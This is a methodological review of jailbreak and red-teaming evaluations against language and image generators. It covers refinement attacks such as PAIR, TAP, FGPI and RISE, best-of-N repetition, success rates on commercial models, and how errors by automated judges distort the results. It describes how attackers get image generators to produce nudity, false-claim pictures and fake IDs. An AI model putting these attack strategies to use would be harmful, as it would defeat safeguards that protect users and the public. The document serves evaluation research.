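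In the postcard example, the assessment might note that the vase has no tag, the advice might be to say where the tag hangs, and the rewrite would add that detail. FGPI aims for a prompt that passes the text detectors and a picture that at least one of five image detectors flags. Xu and colleagues' success rates below require only the flagged picture. Also requiring the prompt to pass the text detectors would lower them by about one to four percentage points.

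Xu and colleagues taught the model these steps with a dataset of more than 6,000 conversations, each with one turn per step. Most start from a harmless prompt that had produced a harmless picture. A larger language model, rather than real testers, wrote the conversations from descriptions of the pictures. When an example had already succeeded, the larger model wrote a harmless version of it to serve as the failed attempt. The dataset therefore contains a language model's idea of how to learn from failure, and few if any records of people doing so.

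On the open generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, the starting prompts succeeded 30% of the time unchanged and 78% of the time after up to three rounds of FGPI. When the model wrote its own starting prompts, success rose from 38% on the first attempt to 54% after one rewrite, 80% after three and 89% after five. Xu and colleagues also made 140 runs against OpenAI's DALL·E 3, a commercial service with its own safety checks. The middle row of the table is 140 minus the other two rows.

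| Outcome on DALL·E 3 | First attempt | Within three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The service rejected the request | 17 | 9 |
| No detector flagged the picture | 44 | 11 |
| At least one detector flagged the picture | 79 | 120 |

Successes rose by 41, while rejections fell by only 8. Most of the gain must have come from runs that had first returned a picture no detector flagged, and reading the picture should help most in those runs. Some of the gain may have come from having more attempts.

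The first-attempt figure is surprisingly high, since it means a commercial service drew forbidden pictures for more than half of the prompts before any refinement. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), of the security company White Circle, give a reason to doubt it. They found no usable code for FGPI, so they rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on a generator of their own with lenient moderation. By the kind of detector FGPI uses, 55 of 75 prompts succeeded (73.3%), but by a judge model they had calibrated against human labels, only 5 did (6.7%). Under strict moderation, no prompts succeeded.

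A rebuilt method may perform worse than the original, and White Circle was promoting a rival. But the two figures come from the same pictures, so a weak rebuild can't explain the gap between them. Many of FGPI's original successes were probably harmless pictures that set off a detector. The rewriting improved when Kharlapenko and colleagues trained their version on the better judge's scores. The share of violating pictures under lenient moderation rose from 2.9% to 8.3%, but success under strict moderation stayed at zero.

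### False claims as convincing pictures

EPIREAL, Ye and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark of false claims, keeps the claim fixed during refinement. In the postcard example, the rewriting model could change the table or the lighting but not the "$24". This prevents goal drift in the claim, though the generator can still draw it wrongly.

The benchmark combines 1,000 claims with ten formats, such as a newspaper page, a phone alert or a documentary photograph, to make 10,000 plain prompts. Refinement then runs for at most ten rounds. In each round, a model that reads images scores whether the generator produced a picture, how fully the picture conveys the claim and how authentic it looks. The program keeps every prompt that no other prompt beats on all three scores, so a prompt that conveys the claim well can be kept even if its picture looks a little fake.

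| Generator | Claims it recognized as false when asked | Success, plain prompts | Success, refined prompts | Documentary photographs, plain | Documentary photographs, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 100% | 77.0% | 97.0% | 23.9% | 95.4% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 100% | 55.8% | 96.5% | 17.5% | 95.2% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 (xAI) | 58.4% | 89.4% | 98.2% | 74.6% | 96.8% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 45.9% | 73.2% | 97.2% | 23.0% | 95.6% |

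GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false when asked directly but still drew evidence for most of them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why the attacks succeeded. Plain prompts already worked about three quarters of the time on average, so refinement had little room to improve on them except in the harder formats.

Documentary photographs were the hardest format. Ye and colleagues attribute this to stronger safeguards, but their scores suggest another explanation. GPT-Image-2's plain photographs averaged 3.99 out of 5 for conveying the claim, and only a 5 counts as success, so many of them evidently came close. A photograph has much less room for words than a newspaper page, which makes it harder to state the claim completely. If that is the main reason, refinement mostly helped the generator convey the full claim and did little to overcome a safeguard. The success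 rates can't settle this because they count both rejected requests and incomplete pictures as failures.

The comparison also favored the refined prompts because they got several rounds and the loop worked to raise the same kind of score that decided success. The loop may therefore have adapted to some of the judge's quirks. A panel of 20 people rated how authentic 1,000 of the pictures looked, but those ratings don't check whether the judge was right about the claims.

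Conventional filters did poorly against these pictures, which is unsurprising because they were built mainly to catch nudity or violence. Six of them stopped between 2% and 57% of attempts, depending on the filter and the generator. Requiring the generator to check the claim before drawing stopped more attempts than any of these filters on all four generators. It stopped 93% on Nano Banana 2, 76% on GPT-Image-2 and 68% on Seedream, but only 35.7% on Grok, where the best conventional filter stopped 32.5%.

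Plain prompts succeed much less often on some other subjects. In *PC²* (2026), none of 240 plainly worded political requests got through, but on one service up to 86% of reworded ones did.

### White Circle's tests of newer generators

White Circle's own method, RISE, refines strategies, which are sets of written instructions from which an attacker model produces many prompts. The service generates three images for each prompt, a judge model scores them, and RISE favors the strategies whose best prompts score highest. On a strict service, nearly every attempt fails, so a single failed prompt provides little information, but RISE can improve a strategy using the one prompt in fifty that nearly worked. Running the same search on individual prompts cut the success rate several-fold on White Circle's local test system.

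Kharlapenko and colleagues used up to 2,500 pictures per commercial model to search for strategies. They then held the five best strategies fixed and used them for another 1,500 pictures, or about 500 prompts. A prompt succeeded if people confirmed explicit nudity in at least one of its three pictures, which gives a higher rate than judging a single picture would. With the fixed strategies, the success rate was 13.3% on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. During the search, it was 5.7% on Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% on GPT-Image-2.

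White Circle's October 2026 results added two newer models. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time on Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, more than double the rates for their predecessors. The cause is unknown. The new generators may produce nudity more readily, or the companies may have changed the checks around them.

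In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, forbidden images got through for 1.41% of prompts with Flare and 1.64% with the previous release, ChatGPT Images 2.0. For sexual content, the figures were 1.04% and 2.07%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so by this measure Flare was no worse than its predecessor. The two results are compatible because OpenAI sent every model the same fixed set of prompts, while White Circle's method searches for whatever works on the model being tested.

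Part of White Circle's difference may also be due to luck, since one search may have found a better strategy than another. White Circle repeated the search three times on its local system but reports one result for each commercial model, and 3.3% of about 500 prompts is only about 16.

An attacker model with its refusals removed wrote the prompts, using strategies that had survived a long search for failures, so none of these rates estimates the chance that an ordinary user will see a nude picture. Estimating that would require a sample of ordinary requests. Even a rate for malicious use would have to account for how many people are willing to run thousands of attempts.

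The rates also cover only nudity. On GPT-Image-2, White Circle estimated success rates of 7% for suicide, 11% for self-injury, 19% for graphic violence and 31% for hateful images. These estimates are rougher than the nudity figures because people agreed less about what counted as a violation.

### Refusing to draw and being unable to draw

When an image misses the objective, a safeguard may have worked, or the generator may not be good enough. One 2026 study found that the identity documents it generated looked unrealistic on every model it tested. A tester who counted only convincing forgeries would have recorded a success rate of zero, but poor image quality stops offering protection once a newer version produces better images.

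Other testers that year got convincing fake IDs. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) describes 75 attempts on 16 models. The 92% in the title is the share of attempts that produced a document of some quality, not the share of models. Every model produced at least one document, but only five made documents realistic enough to deceive a person. For the other eleven, poor quality seems to have been a bigger obstacle than refusal. AI or Not sells software that detects AI-generated content, so it benefits from alarming results, and it announced these results in a press release.

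The same audit found two models that refused a request in their consumer apps but carried it out through the developer interface. The generator can evidently draw the document in these cases, and the refusal comes from the pipeline around it. A tester therefore has to record which interface each result applies to.

A higher refusal rate also doesn't guarantee less harmful failures. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 refused more often than Google's Nano Banana Pro but produced more harmful images when its filters failed. Under the strongest attacks, 54% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with about 20% of Seedream's.

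Image generators also fail at requests that no safeguard would stop. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that a request to sketch a ladder and label one of the parts people stand on failed three times in November 2024 and worked in July 2025. If the request had been for something forbidden, a tester might have attributed the early failures to a safeguard and the later success to a weakened one.

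The museum's tester can check for this with a permitted request of the same difficulty, such as a postcard of the vase with a tag reading "1962". If the generator can't draw that legibly either, the failed price tags are weak evidence about the rule. If it always draws the year cleanly but never the price, the rule or one of the checks is probably responsible.

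## Whether refinement beats simple repetition

When the postcard maker leaves the tag off the vase, the museum's tester can rewrite the description or send the same one again and hope for a better picture. Resending takes no skill and ignores the failed reply. If it works about as well as rewriting, the success rates of refinement methods mostly reflect the number of attempts.

### The arithmetic of asking again

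Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the earlier tries. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If the museum's assistant reveals a price 1% of the times someone asks, a tester who asks 90 times, which is PAIR's budget, has a 60% chance of getting the price at least once, even without learning anything from the replies. Asking 392 times raises the chance to 98%.

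The formula only works if the replies vary. A model that always picks its most likely words will give much the same answer to the same prompt, so resending the prompt gains nothing. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR's targets this way, so PAIR should be compared with 90 new prompts, each written without seeing earlier replies, rather than with one prompt sent 90 times.

The formula also applies to each request separately. Suppose the assistant reveals the price of the vase one time in five but never reveals the price of a clock. The average chance is 10%, which the formula turns into 88% over 20 tries. But the tester will almost certainly get the vase's price and will never get the clock's, so the success rate across the two requests is about 49%. Applying the formula to an average therefore gives an upper limit on what independent repetition could achieve.

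Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a method around these differences between requests. They ran three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 harmful requests. From the first 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points when they applied the formula to each request's observed rate. The latter approach underestimates the success rate because it treats a request with no success in 100 tries as one that will never succeed.

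The ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to a prompt did worse on the first try than a model trained to write attacks. The random-change attack was ahead by 15 tries, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and Lynch, 2024) introduced the random attack, which uses the target's replies only to stop when one is harmful. With 10,000 variations per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also worked on models that take images or audio. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old, but the results show that random variation could often succeed without refinement.

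### One reply against the best of 392

Published comparisons have sometimes given one method far more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study by Huang and colleagues, whose attack drew eight replies from Llama 2 13B under each of 49 sampling settings, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded on 89% of requests. The rival method, the computational search for gibberish-like strings, got one reply per request and succeeded on 31%.

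Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective, but the two figures they compared measure different things. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, in which the judge scores 392 of the 500 strings that the rival's search produces.

To check whether the settings themselves mattered, they also sampled 49 replies per prompt under each one. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above. This hardly changed the average, but a prompt with a 5% chance per reply has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

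The last case from Chouldechova and colleagues is the closest to refinement. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request but trying the plain requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and many of the others were below 60%.

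The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Many prompts on the request list were also borderline or harmless, which favors resending. Even so, 50 plain tries matched or beat most of the methods, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new attack scored on its best try should first beat this baseline.

Multi-turn attacks need the same check. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success on 86% of requests over five turns and 35% with one, and credits the difference to adapting to the target's replies. But five independent tries at 35% could reach up to 88% without any adaptation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists a larger search budget as one possible reason why one multi-turn attack outscores another, along with better prompts and better decisions about what to do next.

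Query budgets also matter with images. When Choi and colleagues gave the rival method about as many queries as their own, the gap between the two methods shrank by more than half.

### Twenty steps against one rewrite

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) compares PAIR with PAP, which rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive, without using the model's replies. Menon and Cheng ran each attack once on 100 harmful requests, giving PAIR 20 steps. The last column shows results on their own metric, explained below.

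| Target | PAIR, 20 steps | PAP, one rewrite | PAIR after the step discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17% | 16% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 25% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 60% | 61% | 48% |

With about 100 requests per cell, chance could easily explain all three differences, so PAIR showed no clear gain from its 19 extra queries. Repeating PAP might have done much better, since 20 independent tries at 16% would succeed up to 97% of the time. Menon and Cheng didn't run that test, so the table doesn't show whether PAIR would beat PAP with the same number of queries.

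PAIR's 17% on Vicuna is also far below the 88% that Chao and colleagues reported. Both teams used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, but little else was the same.

| | Chao and colleagues | Menon and Cheng |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B |
| Attacker model | Mixtral | Gemma 4 12B |
| Judge | Llama Guard | Gemma 4 26B |
| Queries per request | up to 90, in 30 streams of 3 steps | 20 steps, apparently in one stream |
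| Longest reply from the target | 150 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

We can't tell from these studies which difference mattered most. The attacker model is a plausible cause, because Menon and Cheng report that many rewritten prompts stayed so close to the original request that the target still refused. Gemma 4 12B may also have been reluctant to write attacks. A single stream also starts from scratch only once, while the original PAIR does so 30 times.

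### A discount that hides the number of steps

Menon and Cheng's main proposal is a success rate that penalizes extra queries, since each one gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. The score for one request is

score = max(0, *S* − 0.2 × (*k*/*N*)²)

*S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *k* is the number of queries after the first, and *N* is the largest *k* the attack allows. A success on the first query scores 1, one halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one on the last allowed query scores 0.8. The step-discounted success rate is the average of these scores over all requests.

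In the results above, every discounted PAIR rate is exactly 0.8 times the raw rate, so a raw rate of 17% becomes 13.6%. Every success must therefore have taken the maximum penalty, as if it had come on the last step. Menon and Cheng confirm that PAIR used all 20 steps in their experiments, although the original method stops at the first success. The discounted rate therefore doesn't show how many steps PAIR needed. Menon and Cheng report that the discount lowered PAIR's rates by 3.4 to 12 percentage points, and suggest that PAIR's steps use more resources than those of other attacks. But that range only reflects the raw rates, since the reductions are a fifth of 17% and a fifth of 60%.

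Recording the step of the first success would fix this. But the penalty would still depend on the share of its own budget that an attack has used. A success at the end of 250 steps loses the same 0.2 as one at the end of 20, even though the operator had many more chances to catch the longer attack.

### Breadth or depth

PAIR can use its queries to run more streams or to take more steps in each stream. Running more streams worked better in Chao and colleagues' tests because successes were most likely at the first or second query.

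Early successes are weaker evidence against rewriting than they seem. If every query had a 30% chance of success, 30% of streams would succeed at the first query, 21% at the second and 15% at the third, because successful streams stop. Hard requests also make up a growing share of the streams still running. To tell whether rewriting helps, a researcher would need to compare how often a stream that has failed twice succeeds on its third prompt with how often a fresh prompt for the same request succeeds.

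Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) come close to that comparison in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, though they designed their test for another purpose. They ran PAIR with a single stream on 100 harmful requests, using each of its three versions of the attacker model's instructions and allowing one, two or three prompts. Three queries can therefore be either three unrelated first prompts, one from each version, or one first prompt and two rewrites.

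| How the three queries are spent | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Three first prompts, one from each version | 48% | 66% |
| One first prompt and two rewrites, average of the versions | 59% | 67% |
| One first prompt and two rewrites, best version | 69% | 75% |

On Mistral, all three versions did better with rewrites than the three fresh prompts combined. On Qwen, a far smaller and weaker model, rewriting made no difference on average. The fresh prompts performed almost exactly as expected from independent tries at the average first-prompt rates, which would give 49% and 68%. The Mistral result is the best sign in these studies that rewriting adds something beyond repetition.

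The 11-point gap is still only a sign that the replies helped, since it is not large for 100 requests. The attacker model also saw its own earlier prompts, which alone could have helped by keeping it from repeating itself.

The choice of version also mattered, but no version was consistently best. In Chao and colleagues' test on Vicuna, one version alone found 82 of PAIR's 88 successes. That version did worst against Qwen at every depth, while the version Chao and colleagues had usually found least effective did best on both newer targets.

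Maple and colleagues argue that researchers should report the best setting's success rate, the average over all settings, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. For PAIR against Mistral, with nine settings, these figures were 69%, about 40% and 88%. For another attack with 36 settings, they were 81%, 16% and 100%. Maple and colleagues take the high combined figures as evidence that different settings work on different requests. Repetition could explain much of this, though, since 36 independent tries at 16% could also reach nearly 100%. Running the best setting 36 times would have shown how much varying the settings contributed.

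### PAIR against templates that ignore the replies

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares PAIR with a simpler attack, allowing each ten queries per request. At each step, the simpler attack applies one of eight well-known jailbreak templates, chosen at random, to the original request, regardless of the target's earlier replies. The study used 200 harmful requests and repeated every test ten times with different random choices.

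They also measured how much computation each attack needed before half the requests had succeeded, in trillions of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) averaged per request. The table covers the six models on which at least one attack fell below 97%.

| Target | PAIR, success in 10 queries | Templates, success in 10 queries | PAIR, computation to reach 50% | Templates, computation to reach 50% |
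|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised training | 42% | 50% | never reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B after preference training | 75% | 67% | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 79% | 90% | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 94% | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98% | 86% | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 75% | 83% | 45 | 25 |

PAIR did better on three of these models and the templates did better on the other three. The templates reached 50% with less computation on every model, partly because PAIR runs an attacker model at each step. An attacker paying for computing time would usually choose the templates, but one worried about detection would care more about the number of queries.

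The test doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two attacks also use different wording. It used a reduced version of PAIR, in which the attacker model saw only the latest prompt, reply and verdict instead of the full history. The models tested are small open ones on which templates from 2023 still work, while recent frontier models mostly resist them.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) examined how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and sampling more replies to it. The researchers ran five attacks, including PAIR, on four open models, saved every intermediate prompt and sampled many replies to each. Attackers had usually improved the prompt for a long time and checked a single reply at the end. Shifting some of the computation to sampling raised success rates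 by up to 37 percentage points without increasing total computation. The researchers also found that many of the standard ways of improving prompts hardly changed how harmful the replies were. Most of the five attacks search for strings or phrasing by computation, so this finding may not hold for PAIR.

### The results on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* examines the same question on much stronger targets, using only text prompts. Besides the TAP and PAIR tests described earlier, it ran PAP on the same 7,826 requests against all three models, for a total of 15,652 matched TAP and PAP attempts per model. It also ran six fixed templates on the full list of requests against the two older models. The table compares these results with the earlier ones under the same five-judge rule.

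| Attack | Most queries per request | Uses the replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 24 | yes | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (part of the list) | 96 | yes | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP | 1 | no | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates, per attempt | 6 | no | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining weakness. These attacks succeeded most often, but they also had the largest budgets. The template rates look low partly because the study divides successes by attempts, and each request got six attempts. Counted per request, as for TAP, the template rates could be as high as 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. That is still far below TAP, so recent safety training seems to have dealt with the old templates that worked well on the small models.

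The comparison between TAP and PAP is harder to interpret because repeated PAP could score above or below TAP. If every request were equally vulnerable, 24 independent PAP rewrites could reach 52% on Opus 4.8, 10% on Fable 5 and 85% on Fable 5.1, all above TAP's rates. The true rates would be well below these ceilings because the requests differ widely in vulnerability. Against Fable 5.1, PAP succeeded on 15.7% of requests about criminal and economic harm but only 1.0% of those about privacy.

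The target's replies can explain only part of TAP's success. At the first step, TAP sends at most three prompts, all written before the target has replied, and a little over half of its successes against the two Fable models came at that step. The later steps, with up to 21 more queries, therefore added roughly 2 percentage points to its success rate on Fable 5 and 4 on Fable 5.1. Sending 21 new prompts written without the replies would also have produced some of that gain.

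Fable 5 also gave the attacker less to read, returning an empty reply to 44% of the matched attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP therefore came from its empty replies. Under PAP, the success rates among answered attempts still differed, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.7% for Fable 5.

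Fable 5.1's higher PAP rate may also partly reflect the change of attacker model mentioned earlier.

### Controls for a fair test

Some studies have tested refinement loops with part of the feedback removed. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an attack on Qwen3 8B that learns which of 17 kinds of rewrite to try next. It succeeded on 96% of requests, but only 64% when it chose at random. *OrchJail* (2026) reports a similar test on agents that make images, where picking candidate prompts at random instead of by a judge's ranking mainly increased the number of queries. Both results suggest that well-chosen rewrites beat arbitrary ones, but neither test isolates how much reading the target's reply helps.

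Work in formal mathematics suggests that the value also depends on when refinement starts. In *Prover Agent* (2025), a language model writes proofs and a checker returns the errors. When the model started repairs after only one or ten drafts, it solved fewer problems than it did by writing fresh proofs, even after 100 repairs. But fresh proofs stopped helping after about 80 attempts, and repairs that started after 50 or 100 drafts solved more problems. If jailbreaking works the same way, a tester should use the first queries on varied prompts and refine only for objectives that none of those prompts achieve.

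The museum's tester could find out with four versions of the same test. Each would use the same items, target settings, judge and number of queries per item, and stop at the first success:

1. Send the original question repeatedly, without changing it.
2. Have the attacker model write a fresh prompt each time, with an empty history.
3. Run the full loop, but shuffle the replies, so that the history for the vase contains the assistant's replies about other items.
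4. Run the full loop with the real replies.

The difference between the first two versions measures the effect of the attacker model's wording. The third version gives the attacker model its own earlier prompts and some real but uninformative replies, so any gain over the second comes from the history, not from what the replies reveal about the item. Only a gain from the third version to the fourth would show that reading the failed replies helps.

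Repeating the same instruction is only a useful comparison if the target's answers vary, since otherwise every try gives the same result. With 100 items and success rates around 50%, a gap of about 10 points between repetition and refinement can easily be chance, so the tester should use several hundred items or repeat the whole test.

None of the studies described here ran all four versions on a jailbreak. *iFlip* (2026), which has a language model edit harmless text until a classifier changes its label, comes closest in design. It includes one control with no feedback and another with feedback that points to randomly chosen words.

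## Scoring errors and what a success rate can show

Comparisons of refinement with repetition, or of one model with another, depend on a judge's count of successes, and judges make mistakes. In the museum example, a program that looks for the number 24 would count a refusal as a success if the refusal described the vase as one of 24 in the collection. It would also miss "twenty-four dollars."

### How a judge's errors change the rate

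As before, α is the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate is the share of real successes it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures it accepts. For a test with one reply per objective, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a tester should expect to measure:

expected rate = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α))

In their example, two models both have an α of 50%, and the judge scores 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the expected measured success rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second. The models are equally vulnerable but appear 14 points apart, and the judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it is the same for both.

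Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which the researchers' judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual safe replies for harmful ones, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Errors can also depend on the attack. Prompts that end in gibberish-like strings may make a model hallucinate, and some common judges count certain hallucinated replies as successes.

False positives distort low success rates the most. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) describes a judge model that agreed with the majority of three people on 92% of 375 replies to prompts with images. It marked 8.9% of the safe replies as unsafe and missed 7.9% of the unsafe ones. Because 64% of the replies were unsafe, these errors nearly canceled out, and the judge reported 62%. If only 5% had been unsafe, the same judge would have reported about 13%. Franco's success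 rates against recent Claude models are low enough, at 5% to 9%, for false positives to matter, which is a good reason for the strict rule that four of five judges must agree.

### How accurate the judges are

Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges before choosing one for PAIR. Three experts labeled 100 prompt-reply pairs, about half of them jailbreaks, and agreed with one another 95% of the time. The table compares each judge with the experts' majority vote.

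| Judge | Agreement with people | Failures it accepted | Successes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Rule-based program | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small classifier based on BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard over GPT-4 because they considered it worse to count a harmless reply as a jailbreak than to miss a real one. Llama Guard is also an open model, so other researchers can reproduce the results. They write that Llama Guard had the lowest false-positive rate, but the BERT classifier's was lower, though it missed three quarters of the jailbreaks.

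The percentages fit a set of 43 jailbreaks and 57 failures, so Llama Guard's 7% false-positive rate represents four replies and GPT-4's 16% represents nine. With so few failures, Llama Guard's actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%.

A judge can also agree with human labels on most replies and still accept many false successes when real ones are uncommon. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six widely used judges on two sets of human-labeled replies. One set has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals, and people labeled 73 as jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge matched the human labels on 85.5% of these replies, but only 64.7% of the replies it accepted were jailbreaks. A judge that rejected every reply would have matched the labels 78% of the time.

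Mu's figures imply that this judge accepted 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real jailbreaks. The measured success rate would still have been close, at 26% compared with the true 22%, because most of the errors canceled out. That may be accurate enough for estimating the rate, but about a third of the prompts listed as successful would actually have failed, which matters to anyone studying them.

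JADES, the most accurate of the six, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It counted 3.9% of the failures in this set as successes, and 5.8% in the other. JADES's developers built the other set, but JADES also ranked first on this one, which a rival judge's developers built.

### False successes in a loop

Counting the best of many replies raises a success rate even with a perfect judge. An imperfect judge also has many chances to make a mistake in a refinement loop, and the loop stops at the first reply the judge accepts, even if that reply is not a real success.

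Suppose the museum's assistant will never reveal a certain price, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies. If the judge's errors are independent across tries, the formula for repeated tries also applies to false successes, and about 60% of such impossible objectives would be recorded as successes within 90 tries. If a tester had 100 objectives and the loop could achieve only 10 of them, the log would show about 64 successes, and at least 54 of them would be false.

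Missed successes do less damage than false positives because the loop keeps going and the judge may accept a later success. If a judge misses half of the real successes, the tester mostly just needs more queries. A low false-positive rate therefore matters more in a loop than high overall agreement, which supports Chao and colleagues' choice of Llama Guard.

Real scoring errors are not independent, and PAIR's results show how much this can matter. If Llama Guard had wrongly accepted 7% of replies at random, nearly every objective would have been scored as a success within 90 tries. But PAIR recorded no successes on 100 objectives against Claude 2, so Llama Guard must have rejected all of the about 9,000 replies. Most were probably plain refusals, which are easy to recognize.

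Judges' mistakes seem to be concentrated in certain objectives and kinds of reply. Judges record fewer false successes when a target refuses plainly. But refinement tries to move the target away from plain refusals, and some of the resulting replies will be ambiguous, which makes judges more likely to score them wrongly.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks, including PAIR, on four open models and used an automatic judge to pick out replies that looked like successes. People then labeled 6,642 of these replies, and the paper compared their labels with the verdicts of four other judges. On a subset with equal numbers of real and false successes, the four judges did only slightly better than chance.

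The researchers included only replies that the first judge had accepted, which left out the easy refusals, so their results don't show that judges are useless on ordinary replies. But accepted replies are the right ones to check because a loop reports them as successes.

The errors also changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, the attack that randomly changes a prompt had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its accepted replies that people had confirmed. That attack makes by far the most tries per request, so it has the most chances to collect false positives. The researchers classify PAIR as independent of the judge, but Chao and colleagues' version uses the judge's score to refine its prompts.

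The usual remedy is to have people, or a judge that played no part in the loop, rescore the accepted replies against the original objective. A second judge model only helps if it makes different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too, so a panel of models can't fully replace people. The researchers also recommend collecting several accepted replies per objective instead of stopping at the first. This makes it more likely that at least one meets the objective, but several replies can be wrongly accepted even when the objective is out of reach, so someone still has to read them.

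Rescoring after the test can make the success rate too low. If the loop stopped at a false success after five tries, the other 85 might have produced a real one. The museum can avoid this by having a person check each apparent success as it occurs and resuming the loop if the success was false.

### Judges of images and replies to images

Automated judges also do badly on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, which refinement can easily drift toward. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had people label 2,869 replies from 20 models that read images. Of the 1,435 replies to ten harmless prompts, people considered 45 harmful, while the automated judges flagged 352.

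On those prompts, the judges' majority vote flagged 23.4% of the harmless replies as harmful and missed 42.2% of the harmful ones. By the formula, these error rates should produce about 351 flagged replies, of which only 26 would be harmful. The judges did better on harmful prompts, where they flagged 10% of the harmless replies and missed 18.3% of the harmful ones. A judge's accuracy on openly harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy after the loop has made the requests milder.

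Automatic checks of generated images vary at least as much. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three safety checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. The checkers agreed with the labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images.

Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the two kinds of error separately on about 1,300 human-labeled images. The table shows the range of results for nudity across four commercial image generators.

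| Judge | Share of flagged images that people confirmed | Share of real violations it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, a nudity detector | 17% to 71% | 5% to 24% |
| InternVL2, a general image-reading model | 19% to 35% | 79% to 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with strict written criteria | 51% to 68% | 70% to 91% |

NudeNet missed most violations, while most of the images that InternVL2 flagged were harmless. Gemini did best overall, but people still rejected many of its positives. The success rates given earlier for White Circle's best strategies count only images that people confirmed. Counting every image that Gemini flagged would have raised them from 13.3% to 24.4% on DALL·E 3, from 9.5% to 15.8% on Nano Banana 2 and from 3.3% to 5.1% on GPT-Image-2.

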